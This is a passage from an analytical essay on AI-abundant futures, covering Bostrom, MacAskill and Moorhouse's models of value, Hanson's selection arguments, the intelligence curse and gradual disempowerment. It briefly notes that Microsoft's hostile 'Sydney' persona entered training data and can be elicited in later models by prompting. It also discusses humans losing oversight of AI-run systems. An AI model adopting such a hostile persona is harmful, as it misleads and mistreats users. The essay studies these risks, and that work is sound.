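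Hammerton's criticism is more philosophical. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires producing something of value, which nobody could do if machines made all human effort redundant. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and he develops a theory of meaning on which that can be enough. Hammerton accepts the theory as a contender, but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, so nobody can tell whether the exchange is a good one.

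In Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»* (2026), Bostrom says that many people base their self-esteem on supporting a family or having a skill that others need, and that they would lose this basis if AI surpassed them at everything. The AI Philosopher, a newsletter, objects that children and pensioners can play only because other adults work, and that a society of people who take and never give would be a society of freeloaders.

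The charge of freeloading fails if machines do the work without being harmed by it, because then nobody is burdened. The wish to be useful is a harder problem, especially if people need to give support as well as receive it, as the student trial of an AI friend suggested. People could edit that wish away too, but it also makes the grandson practise the fiddle, so removing it would take away the motive behind one of Bostrom's better answers.

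Bostrom writes that we should look for the best trajectory rather than the best state. This suits a world where people can edit their own wants, because each edit changes the person who chooses the next one. Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, an essay for Google DeepMind's institute, also avoids a finished design. He draws lessons from the turmoil of the twentieth century and argues for a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope. When people edit their wants, humility would mean at least starting with changes they can undo, and living with each one for a while before choosing another.

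## MacAskill and Moorhouse on why abundance may not be enough

People who can edit their wants could come to love almost any life, even one spent carving table legs, so their contentment is poor evidence that their world is good. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue more broadly that a rich, free and happy society could miss most of what it might have achieved, even if nobody edited their wants. The research group Forethought published their two essays on the subject in August 2025.

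### Measuring a future against the best one

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare reaching a very good future with sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew are more likely to reach it if the island is large and close, if they navigate well, or if only one of their boats has to land. *No Easy Eutopia* is about the size of the island, and the other essay is about the crew.

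To set their scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse rank all the ways the future could go, weighted by how likely each one is. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, so there is one chance in 10,000 of doing better. They give it a value of 1 and human extinction a value of 0. A mostly-great future is worth at least 0.5.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to assign values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (the best feasible future). If a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3. A future falls short of mostly great if it would be better to toss a coin between the best feasible future and extinction. Most people would be horrified by that coin toss, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. They also don't say that anyone should toss the coin, because it may be wrong to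 take such risks with other people's lives.

### A utopia with hidden flaws

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. They bargain instead of going to war. Earth is a natural paradise, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. The description leaves open how people spend their days, so the former electrician who restores church organs would fit in well, but so would someone who plans weddings or plays golf.

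Moorhouse and MacAskill think an abundant society could still be making a terrible mistake without noticing, as most past societies did. Many people in slave-owning societies saw nothing wrong with slavery, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think people today make a comparable mistake about factory farming. They add that people with very different moral views, such as religious traditionalists and socialists, agree that the present world is deeply flawed but would name different flaws.

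Digital minds are their most persuasive example. Suppose some AI systems in the common-sense utopia have experiences, and they far outnumber people. People own them, as they own software now. The systems never complain, because companies have designed them to enjoy serving. They don't suffer, so the utopia still fits its description, but their lives might be much worse than they could have been, or it might be wrong to own them at all. Giving them full rights would also be risky, because digital minds could multiply much faster than humans. If they had the vote, they would soon be the majority of voters and could decide how everyone lives.

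The size of the population raises a similar difficulty, because views in population ethics disagree about which sizes are good. On the "total view", the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a small society of very happy people achieves only a fraction of the value it could. On a "critical-level view", only wellbeing above some threshold counts in favour of a life, and a vast population of mildly happy people could be worse than no population at all.

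People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well, and waste resources as a result. They might build a civilisation of scholars and explorers when only pleasant experience matters and the same resources could have run blissful machines, or they might run those machines when knowledge and friendship matter too.

Someone who cares mainly about existing people can dismiss the worry about population size. The worry about digital minds is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that a mind's interests count even when it can't complain. It also shows a gap in any argument that judges how good a society is by what its people want, since those people may not be the only ones affected.

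### Multiplying the ways to go wrong

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a toy model to show how one flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. Suppose the value of the future, V, is the product of N factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the factors are independent. The average of each factor is then 1/2. For independent quantities, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so:

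E(V) = (1/2)^N

With five factors, the expected value is 1/32, or about 0.03, although the average factor is still 0.5. A single low score can make the product low even when the other scores are high. For example, 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02.

In the five-factor model, the median future has a value of about 0.009, and the future at the 75th percentile has a value of 0.034. A few very good futures pull the average up. The essay gives the best feasible future a value of 0.48, but that is the model's value at the 99.9th percentile. The essay defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, where the model's value is 0.64. A mostly-great future then needs at least half of that, 0.32, and only about one future in 160 reaches it.

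These results depend heavily on both independence and multiplication. The table shows what happens to the same five factors if either assumption changes.

| How the five factors combine | Average value | Share of futures that are mostly great |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, multiplied | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Always equal to one another, multiplied | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent, averaged | 0.50 | 62% |

The factors are unlikely to be independent. A society that treats digital minds well because it argues carefully and listens to unpopular opinions would probably do better than average on other questions too. The factors wouldn't be exactly equal, as they are in the table's second row, but the truth is probably between the first two rows.

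Multiplying the factors implies that no strength can make up for a weakness. That is true of a bridge with a missing section, but lives and societies don't seem to work quite like that. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that someone for whom everything is going well except for chronic pain may have a level of wellbeing closer to an average person's than to a very fortunate person's. That is plausible, but it falls well short of showing that one bad factor makes a life worth almost nothing, and many people in chronic pain are very glad to be alive.

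The model also can't represent futures worse than extinction, such as one with trillions of miserable digital minds. Allowing negative factors would not fix this, because two negative factors multiply to a positive one, so a civilisation that tormented both its animals and its digital minds could be scored as a success. Moorhouse says in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he and MacAskill left negative futures out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely. Including them would lower the expected value of the future, perhaps below zero, and make a modest but safe society look much better by comparison.

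### How much of the universe is enough

The second argument in *No Easy Eutopia* is about scale. On some moral views, doubling the resources, if they are used equally well, always doubles the value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Settling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because the best use of a galaxy may be many times better than an ordinary good one. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey as a hint of how widely experiences differ. More than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

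On these unlimited views, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this implication is unattractive. Anyone who finds it absurd has a reason to think that value has a ceiling. If a common-sense utopia is already halfway to that ceiling, a mostly-great future might be fairly easy to reach.

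Their reply is that a ceiling helps only in special cases. It has to apply to the difference humanity makes. If it applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that doubling it still roughly doubles its value. The other condition concerns how good and bad things combine. Suppose x star systems of good life are worth:

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

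Suppose f(n) is the value of n star systems, each home to a common-sense utopia. One such system is worth 0.5, and no number of them can be worth more than 1. Consider a civilisation spread over 10^22 systems, one of which is as bad as each of the others is good. If good and bad are valued separately, each with its own ceiling, the total is f(10^22 − 1) − f(1), or about 0.5, so the one bad system cancels half the value of all the others. If the bad system is instead subtracted from the good ones before f is applied, the total is f(10^22 − 2), which is almost exactly 1, and the bad system hardly matters.

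Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to keep good and bad separate. They point out that combining them also has a strange result, because adding one pleasant star system to a huge civilisation with equal amounts of good and bad would lift it from no better than extinction to mostly great. They conclude that only a narrow range of moral views is easy to satisfy.

But counting types of view doesn't settle how plausible each one is. It is at least as strange to say that one bad star spoils half the value of 10^22 good ones. Most people's hopes for the future don't follow any of these formulas. In a footnote to their other essay, the two philosophers consider someone who would be satisfied if she, her family and her friends lived good lives and the future wasn't abjectly bad. They answer that anyone reading the essay probably doesn't hold such a view. That may well be true, but most of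 the people who would live with abundance won't have read the essay, and they may hold that view.

Perhaps the sensible response is to admit uncertainty and average across moral views. In the essay's example, the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view that sets no limit on value and 0.8 on each of two views that do. With equal confidence in all three, the average is 0.53, which just qualifies as mostly great.

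Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it gives the best feasible future a value of 1 on every view, however large the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Someone who averaged this way would then have had to cut the weight of the unlimited view by a factor of more than a billion, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer methods that give unlimited views more influence, and the common-sense utopia does worse under those methods. Whether abundance is enough therefore depends partly on how to compare moral theories, which is an unsolved problem.

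### Whether riches make people generous

A crew can reach even a tiny island if they steer for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines the hope that very rich people will run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest on others. A simple formula shows why this is a reasonable hope. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is:

u = ln(c) + a·g

She spends c on herself and g on other people, and a measures how much she cares about them. An extra pound spent on herself adds 1/c, which shrinks as she spends more, while an extra pound given away always adds a. She therefore spends on herself until 1/c falls to a, at c = 1/a, and gives away the rest.

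If 1/a is £100,000, she gives nothing when she has £80,000. When she has £1 million, she gives away £900,000, or 90%. With £1 billion, she gives away 99.99%. If she cared only a tenth as much about other people, she would still give away 99.9% of her billion. In a sufficiently rich society, even weakly altruistic people would give away most of their money.

One selfish want that never fades is enough to reverse this. Suppose she also likes owning galaxies, and spends k on them:

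u = ln(c) + a·g + b·k

Each pound spent on galaxies adds b, however many she already has. If b is even slightly larger than a, she spends 1/b on ordinary comforts, puts the rest into galaxies and gives nothing away at any level of wealth, even though she cares about other people as much as before. Forethought's other examples include thousands more years of bliss, shrines to oneself and having more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. The last is a positional good, so rivals could go on spending forever without either being satisfied.

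Real people are less extreme, since collectors get bored and donors run out of good causes. But the formula shows that in a very rich society, the desire that matters most is the one that fades most slowly as people get richer, and this may not be concern for others. It could also be devotion to a mistaken ideology, which would make people generous without doing much good.

Billionaires provide a rough test. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. MacAskill (2025) explains the $50 billion figure in *Better Futures*, the collected edition of the essays. People worth more than $30 million gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, so billionaires are assumed to have given about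 a quarter of the total.

Billionaires have become richer since then. Forbes put their wealth at $20.1 trillion in March 2026, while Altrata (2026), a firm that tracks the wealthy, put it at $15.1 trillion for 2025. According to NonProfit PRO's *Ultra High Net Worth Donors Hit Record High, Expanding Major-Gift Prospects*, everyone worth more than $30 million held $63.8 trillion in total. Billionaires held 24% of that total by Altrata's estimate, and 24% of $190 billion is about $45 billion.

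That estimate is probably too low, because it is based on giving in 2022. The fifty largest American donors gave about $16 billion in 2024 and $22.4 billion in 2025, according to The Independent's *Top 50 US philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025* (2026). If billionaires everywhere had increased their giving by the same 40%, the $50 billion would now be $70 billion.

| Estimate of billionaires' wealth | Income at 5% | Share given if they give $45 billion | Share given if they give $70 billion |
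|---|---|---|---|
| Altrata, $15.1 trillion | $755 billion | 6% | 9% |
| Forbes, $20.1 trillion | $1,005 billion | 4.5% | 7% |

So the original 6% holds up fairly well. The list of fifty is an imperfect guide to the trend because it includes a $3.1 billion bequest from Paul Allen and evidently leaves out MacKenzie Scott. She gave about $7 billion according to Quartz (2026), more than the $4.3 billion that put Michael Bloomberg at the top of the list.

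A 5% return is also modest for a boom. Fortune (2026) reports that billionaires' wealth grew by 16% in 2025, while giving by individual Americans rose by only 1.4% after inflation. Over the past decade, the value of the average billionaire's art, yachts, jets, sports teams and similar possessions grew by 13.3% a year, according to Altrata. Some of that growth must come from rising prices, but it suggests that the very rich still find things they want to buy.

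Annual giving may still be a misleading measure, because some billionaires plan to give their money away later or leave it to charity when they die. MacAskill notes that donations could be 20% to 50% of what billionaires spend rather than reinvest. InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give more, and that other new AI billionaires seem willing to give away much of their wealth. But pledging money is easier than giving it, and heirs will receive a large part of the $6.6 trillion that Altrata expects billionaires to pass on over the next decade.

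A better test is whether people give a larger share as they get richer, as the first formula predicts. Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the share given, and says the correlation may be negative within rich countries. This is stronger evidence against the hope than the 6% figure, but it doesn't refute the hope, because nobody has yet been as rich as people might become, and recipients in the German basic income trial gave more to others.

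### Reasons to doubt that people will agree

Generous people also have to know what is worth paying for. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt a claim made by some readers of the essay's drafts, that with superintelligent advice even a dictator would work out what was right and then do it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that people with very different values now agree on a lot, but think this is mainly because health, money and education are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values knowledge can both vote for a new hospital. Once everyone is healthy, they may disagree about whether to build machines that produce bliss or a better telescope.

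People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their views could move further apart as they reflect more. If two walkers set out from the same spot and wander at random, walking a hundred times as long leaves them, on average, ten times as far apart. But reflection need not be random. If some moral arguments really are better than others, careful thinkers might come to hold similar views.

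That possibility depends on whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, people might discover them and find them too strange or demanding to follow. If they don't, it is hard to see what would lead everyone to the same moral views. Even two people who think only pleasure matters would still have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

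Forethought is sceptical that AI advisers would close the gap, since politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook. People may not want to act on their own reflections either. You would probably still buy your partner a birthday present even if you knew that, after countless years of thought, you would see no reason to put their interests above a stranger's. This makes it harder to judge a life by the person's considered preferences, as the definition of a degenerate outcome does. A person may reasonably trust the views she would reach after a weekend of reflection, but not those she would reach after a million years.

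One objection is that people don't need to agree if each comes to want the others to get what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that reflection could change everyone so much that this hope resembles a six-year-old's certainty that she and her classmate will always be best friends.

### Bargains and threats

Forethought puts more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side thinks improve the world. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, he can agree to recycle in return for her not littering. The "stratified utopia", in which groups with different ambitions divide up the galaxies, relies on the same kind of bargain.

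Trade could also help digital minds that have no say in how they are treated. If most people didn't care about these minds but treating them well cost little, a small group that did care could pay for it. A single society might also satisfy several moral views at once. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings that have both.

Trade achieves much less when everyone wants as much as possible of the same thing. Suppose three equally powerful groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose, and think the others' purposes worthless. Each gets a third of the galaxies, so by its own standard the future is worth about 0.33, too little to count as mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that if one person in 100 had altruistic wants, these altruists might make up about a tenth of the people whose wants grow without limit. They would start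 with too few resources for a mostly-great future unless the rest of that group wanted compatible things.

While people still lack houses and medical care, they might accept a bargain that gives them these things and leaves most of the galaxies to others. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may be the kind that never fade however much they get, so they would ask for more. An early bargain could therefore leave more for everyone else, provided people keep to it. Trade also fails if a few people hold all the power, if a majority bans what a minority values most, or if competition determines the future before anyone can bargain over it.

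People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. If he gives in, he has fewer resources left for anything good. People with decent values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who do, even if nobody carried out a threat.

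MacAskill uses a simple calculation to show how much threats could reduce the value of the future. Suppose people spend 99% of all resources on good things and 1% on carrying out the worst threats. If good and bad things count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than extinction.

In draft work, MacAskill estimates that suffering and other bad things should count roughly four to ten times as much as good ones. With those weights, the future would still be worth 0.89 to 0.95. At the higher weight, threats would have to consume about 9% of all resources to cancel out everything good. The danger therefore depends on how common such threats would be, which MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied in depth. They aren't sure that a legal system could reliably prevent threats,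 because it is hard to define a threat in a way that everyone would accept.

### Five to ten per cent of the best

MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10% because of the arguments about agreement and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. The estimate is a judgement, not the output of a model. An expected value of 7% could mean a 7% chance of the best feasible future and almost nothing otherwise, or the certainty of a future 7% as good as the best feasible one.

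The estimate affects which work should take priority. In MacAskill's illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of survival, and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best possible one. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 percentage points of value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 points. But the comparison ignores how hard each task is. People know roughly how to make a pandemic less likely, but hardly anyone knows how to make the next million years ideal. MacAskill accepts this and says only that the two kinds of work are similarly important.

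A low score can also sound bleaker than it is. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse writes that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be wildly better than the present, and that all the joy and discovery in it would be real. Today's world might score close to zero on this scale even with all its suffering removed. An enlightened society whose members loved their lives might score 0.0001 because it stayed in one solar system. A person who wonders whether her grandchildren will be glad to live with abundance would learn much more from a comparison with the present than from this score.

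A reader in the same discussion accepts that the island is tiny but doubts that anyone should steer for it. Since Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the crew to miss it, he would rather improve the ship, so that society keeps getting better wherever it ends up. MacAskill's practical aim is closer to this than the island metaphor suggests. He thinks we should assume that we have almost no idea what the best future looks like, and should aim for "viatopia", his term for a society that can guide itself towards very good outcomes because it reflects carefully and keeps many possibilities open. The remaining disagreement would affect irreversible choices. People content with a good society might let the first settlers keep whatever star systems they reach, while people still seeking the best one would want to postpone that decision.

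## Futures that nobody chooses: competition, selection and lost bargaining power

Humanity can postpone a decision about the stars only if somebody is able to make it. The case for a chaotic outcome is that perhaps nobody will be. Most people could want an enlightened society and still not get one, because groups with other habits grew faster, or because governments and companies no longer had any reason to do what most people asked.

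### How farming replaced hunting

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone half satisfied, as well as markets and elections that people set up on purpose.

His main example is farming. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering does, so farming societies were larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced. The geographer Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

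The same kind of selection could act on digital minds. If companies copy the hardest workers most often, then after many rounds the typical mind might care only about its job. It might even have no experiences, if consciousness turned out to be useless for work. In space, settlers who used all their resources to build more ships would reach more stars than settlers who used some for music.

Three things could prevent this. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but that nobody likes. Strong agreements between states could do the same without a single ruler. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its rivals. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these, then:

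P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Someone who puts the three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% has to accept at least a 21% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming humans don't die out or lose control to AI first. To get below 1%, they could lower all three to about 21%, or keep the first two and lower the third to about 2%.

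The argument's weak point is its condition, because countries today do many things that put them at a disadvantage, even though there is no world government and only patchy agreements. Assadi gives the example of strict limits on nuclear power, and accepts that choice and imitation probably matter more than selection today. He offers two reasons why this may not last. Technology now changes too fast for selection to favour the institutions best suited to it, but progress may slow down. People are also rich enough to withstand mistakes, and that may be temporary too.

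### The dream time

Robin Hanson gives the second reason in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He argues that we live in a brief age when wealth lets people act on wildly false beliefs and still have long, happy lives. He expects our descendants to live closer to subsistence and to behave more in ways that help them survive and reproduce.

The argument depends on limits to growth. If today's population of eight billion grew by 1% a year for 10,000 years, which is about as long as people have farmed, there would be roughly a thousand people for every atom in the Earth. Population growth has to stop long before then. If wealth stops growing first, each person's share shrinks until parents can barely support their children.

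But the United Nations expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, and people in rich countries already have too few children to replace themselves. In *dreamtime drift*, Hanson answers that some unusual groups grow much faster than average, such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect who live in farming colonies in North America. His forecast therefore depends on whether such groups keep growing.

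### Birth rates and the children who leave

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and its couples have four children each, so it doubles every generation. Other couples have 1.5 children, so the rest of the population shrinks by a quarter each generation. After five generations, or about 140 years, there are 32 group members and 23.5 other people for every 100 people at the start, so the group makes up 58% of the population.

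In this example, as in the earlier one about the sect with seven children per couple, nobody ever leaves. Now suppose that a share q of the group's children leave in each generation, and then have as few children as everyone else. If H is the size of the group and M the size of the majority, the next generation is:

H′ = 2(1 − q)H

M′ = 0.75M + 2qH

The leavers replenish the majority, so the group's share levels off once both sides are growing at the same rate.

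| Share of children who leave | Group's share after five generations | When it becomes the majority | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | Fifth generation | Nearly 100% |
| 15% | 34% | Seventh generation | 76% |
| 25% | 21% | Ninth generation | 60% |
| 50% | 4% | Never | 20% |

Some real groups are near the top of this table. According to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College, there were about 178,000 Amish people in North America in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024, so their number doubles roughly every 20 years. About 85% of their children join the church as adults. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) women average between six and seven children. Haredim are about 14% of the population, and the government projects that they will be about a third by 2065. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2016, 94% of Israeli Jews who had grown up Haredi were still Haredi.

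Other cases are less favourable to Hanson, including his own example. Hutterite women averaged around ten children in the middle of the twentieth century, and have had about half as many in recent decades. Women in Catholic Quebec had about four children each in the late 1950s and fewer than 1.5 by the mid-1980s. Hardly any of them had to leave Quebec or break with their families to have fewer children, because the whole society changed at once. The formula doesn't account for such a change, and that possibility is probably the main reason to distrust projections over several generations. The Amish, for example, would have to keep growing at their present pace for another two centuries to match today's American population.

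Fast-growing minorities also rely on the rest of society. The Amish are pacifists who depend on other people's soldiers for protection, and many Haredi men study religious texts full-time with help from the state. A majority couldn't live like that today, but it could if machines did the farming, the policing and most of the childcare.

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander imagines artificial wombs and robot nannies that would let one person have thousands of children. Such abundance could make selection much faster, but a government that paid everyone a basic income would then have to limit births.

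Hanson goes further in *Staying Like Foragers*. He thinks our civilisation will probably fall and that descendants of the Amish and Haredim might build something like its replacement. Population figures show that these groups are growing, but they don't show that everyone else's civilisation will collapse. The Amish would presumably be pleased with a largely Amish world, but nobody would have chosen it on behalf of everyone else.

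### States that can live without their citizens

People can lose their influence even if nobody outbreeds them. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, begins by arguing that governments and companies look after ordinary people because they produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. For example, a state builds schools because it wants engineers it can tax, and a software company does its programmers' laundry because it needs their work.

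If AI does the work, the first reason disappears, because the state can tax AI companies instead and no longer recovers what it spends on schools. This is also a problem for Imas's forecast of an economy of human services. Drago and Laine agree that most parents would still want a human teacher, but parents with no income couldn't pay one, and the state would have little reason to.

In an earlier essay, to which Alexander was replying, Laine also worries that social positions would become fixed. If everyone's AI adviser invested equally well, everyone's savings would grow at the same rate. A woman with $10 million would stay a thousand times richer than a man with $10,000, however rich both became, and he would have no job or business through which to catch up. He might live very well, but a person's importance would depend on what their family owned when transformative AI arrived, much as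 it once depended on an ancestor's conduct in battle.

Alexander thinks voters would tolerate this less than they tolerate billionaires now. Today's rich can argue that taxing them would slow the economy, but immortal plutocrats with no work to do would have no such excuse. If taxes made large fortunes grow more slowly than the economy, the gap would eventually close. He finds this fairly likely, but it requires voters to stay in control of the government, which the intelligence curse calls into question.

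### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states allow a partial test, because their governments already live on money that their citizens don't earn. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had a single autocrat throughout. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where most people stayed extremely poor.

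Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman, for example, took power in 1970 during a rebellion. Drago and Laine reply that a government with AI surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear, and that a ruler who bought peace with welfare could always go back to repression. Their reply is plausible and makes Oman a poor model for an autocracy with advanced AI.

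Norway is the great success among oil producers, with an oil fund of over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. But it had a stable democracy, honest officials and a free press before it found oil. A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, also cited in The Intelligence Curse, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly high levels of democracy beforehand did not. Today's rich democracies would also be established democracies before the money from AI arrived.

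However, oil supplies only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue. Norwegians still pay income tax, run the ministries and serve in the army, so Norway doesn't show how a democracy would treat people it didn't need for anything.

Scholars also dispute whether the political curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that relying on oil had not made them more autocratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross answered in 2014 that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over the profits that foreign oil companies had been keeping. If they are right, the political effect of income depends on who collects it as well as on its source. The profits from AI now go mostly to private companies, which might become powerful enough to resist the state or buy its favour.

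The Gulf states also complicate the argument. In Qatar, migrants make up about 94% of the workforce, but only citizens receive most welfare benefits, including a minimum pension worth over $5,700 a month. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), the source of these figures, offers Qatar as a model of humanity living off a workforce of machines. On a simple version of the intelligence curse, Qatar should favour the migrants, since it can't run without them. It favours its citizens instead, so citizenship evidently matters more than economic usefulness.

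But a ruler can take citizenship away. Kuwait's emir suspended parliament in May 2024, and his government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, who had no vote that could stop it. Many of them were women who had gained citizenship through marriage.

Barnett and colleagues find a broader reason for optimism in the past century, when public social spending in rich countries rose from under 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%. They argue that the rich would have prevented this long ago if they could have. They have an interest in this conclusion because their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, but the rise in spending is real.

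The reason governments began spending more on their citizens matters more than how long they have done so. Over the same century, workers won the vote, formed unions and fought in mass armies. If governments spent more because they needed these people, spending could fall as that need declines. Pensioners are better evidence for optimism, because governments spend heavily on them after they stop working. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and their working children would otherwise have to support them.

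### Drift without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from the state to the economy and culture. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and buying, but also because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
2. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
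3. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
4. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when rich companies pay for both lobbyists and advertising.
5. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

Competition can remove people from decisions even if every machine does what its owner asked. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to one that doesn't, so even managers who would prefer to keep human approval give it up.

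The argument about culture is the most original. Throughout history, a belief that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such a belief circulating without healthy people to carry it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's chatbot in 2023. People wrote about Sydney so much that it entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

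Fixing one problem can make another worse. If the government taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people can buy what they need, but their income then comes from a government that no longer depends on them. *Position* (2026) accepts the comparison with oil states and recommends that governments tax AI use soon, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax would also make AI a main source of the state's income, which is how the intelligence curse begins.

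The drift could stop at different points. In "relative disempowerment", people grow richer while their share of wealth and decisions shrinks towards nothing. In "absolute disempowerment", AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Virtual worlds and pleasant drugs might still be cheap, and people might turn to them because they could not afford anything better. A visitor could easily mistake this for a degenerate outcome caused by people's tastes.

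Disempowerment can also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts it as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Rich citizens who still had votes and honest information might well regain their influence.

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks the economic step of the argument fails. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the machines. If AI systems did earn wages, competition from new copies would push their pay down to roughly the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. So he expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people, but still to be held by humans.

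Those few would be perhaps a few dozen people running the leading states and companies. Davidson argues that with truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming and could agree to avoid it. He guesses that if AI does what it is told, the loss of all human control is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. He calls his notes very rough, and the guess is not based on a model.

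Defenders of the argument answer that formal ownership can become empty. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king can't spend the revenue. This example illustrates where drift might end better than how it happens, since English kings lost their power partly through a civil war and the execution of a king. Even if Davidson were right, most people would gain little, because a family with no say in its future is hardly better off if forty strangers have one.

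In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in these scenarios barely react. Every feedback loop makes matters worse, and none leads to a strike, a new party or a ban. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He also expects countries to diverge, with the European Union perhaps better placed than the United States to absorb the loss of jobs.

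Davidson is right that people will resist, but the examples suggest timing matters. The loom-breakers lost, while the screenwriters won protections because studios still needed scripts. A strike by people whose work nobody needs would achieve nothing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait and let future AI systems sort it out, which *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* describes as a common response among researchers. Davidson sees the slow pace as a reason to deal with the problem as it emerges, but that works only if people notice it while they can still refuse to do important work.

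### Agreements, refuges and locked-in decisions

Assadi takes the possibility of prevention seriously, and some forms of it look more likely to succeed under abundance. People have sometimes restrained competition without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They enforced the system themselves. States similarly agreed to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

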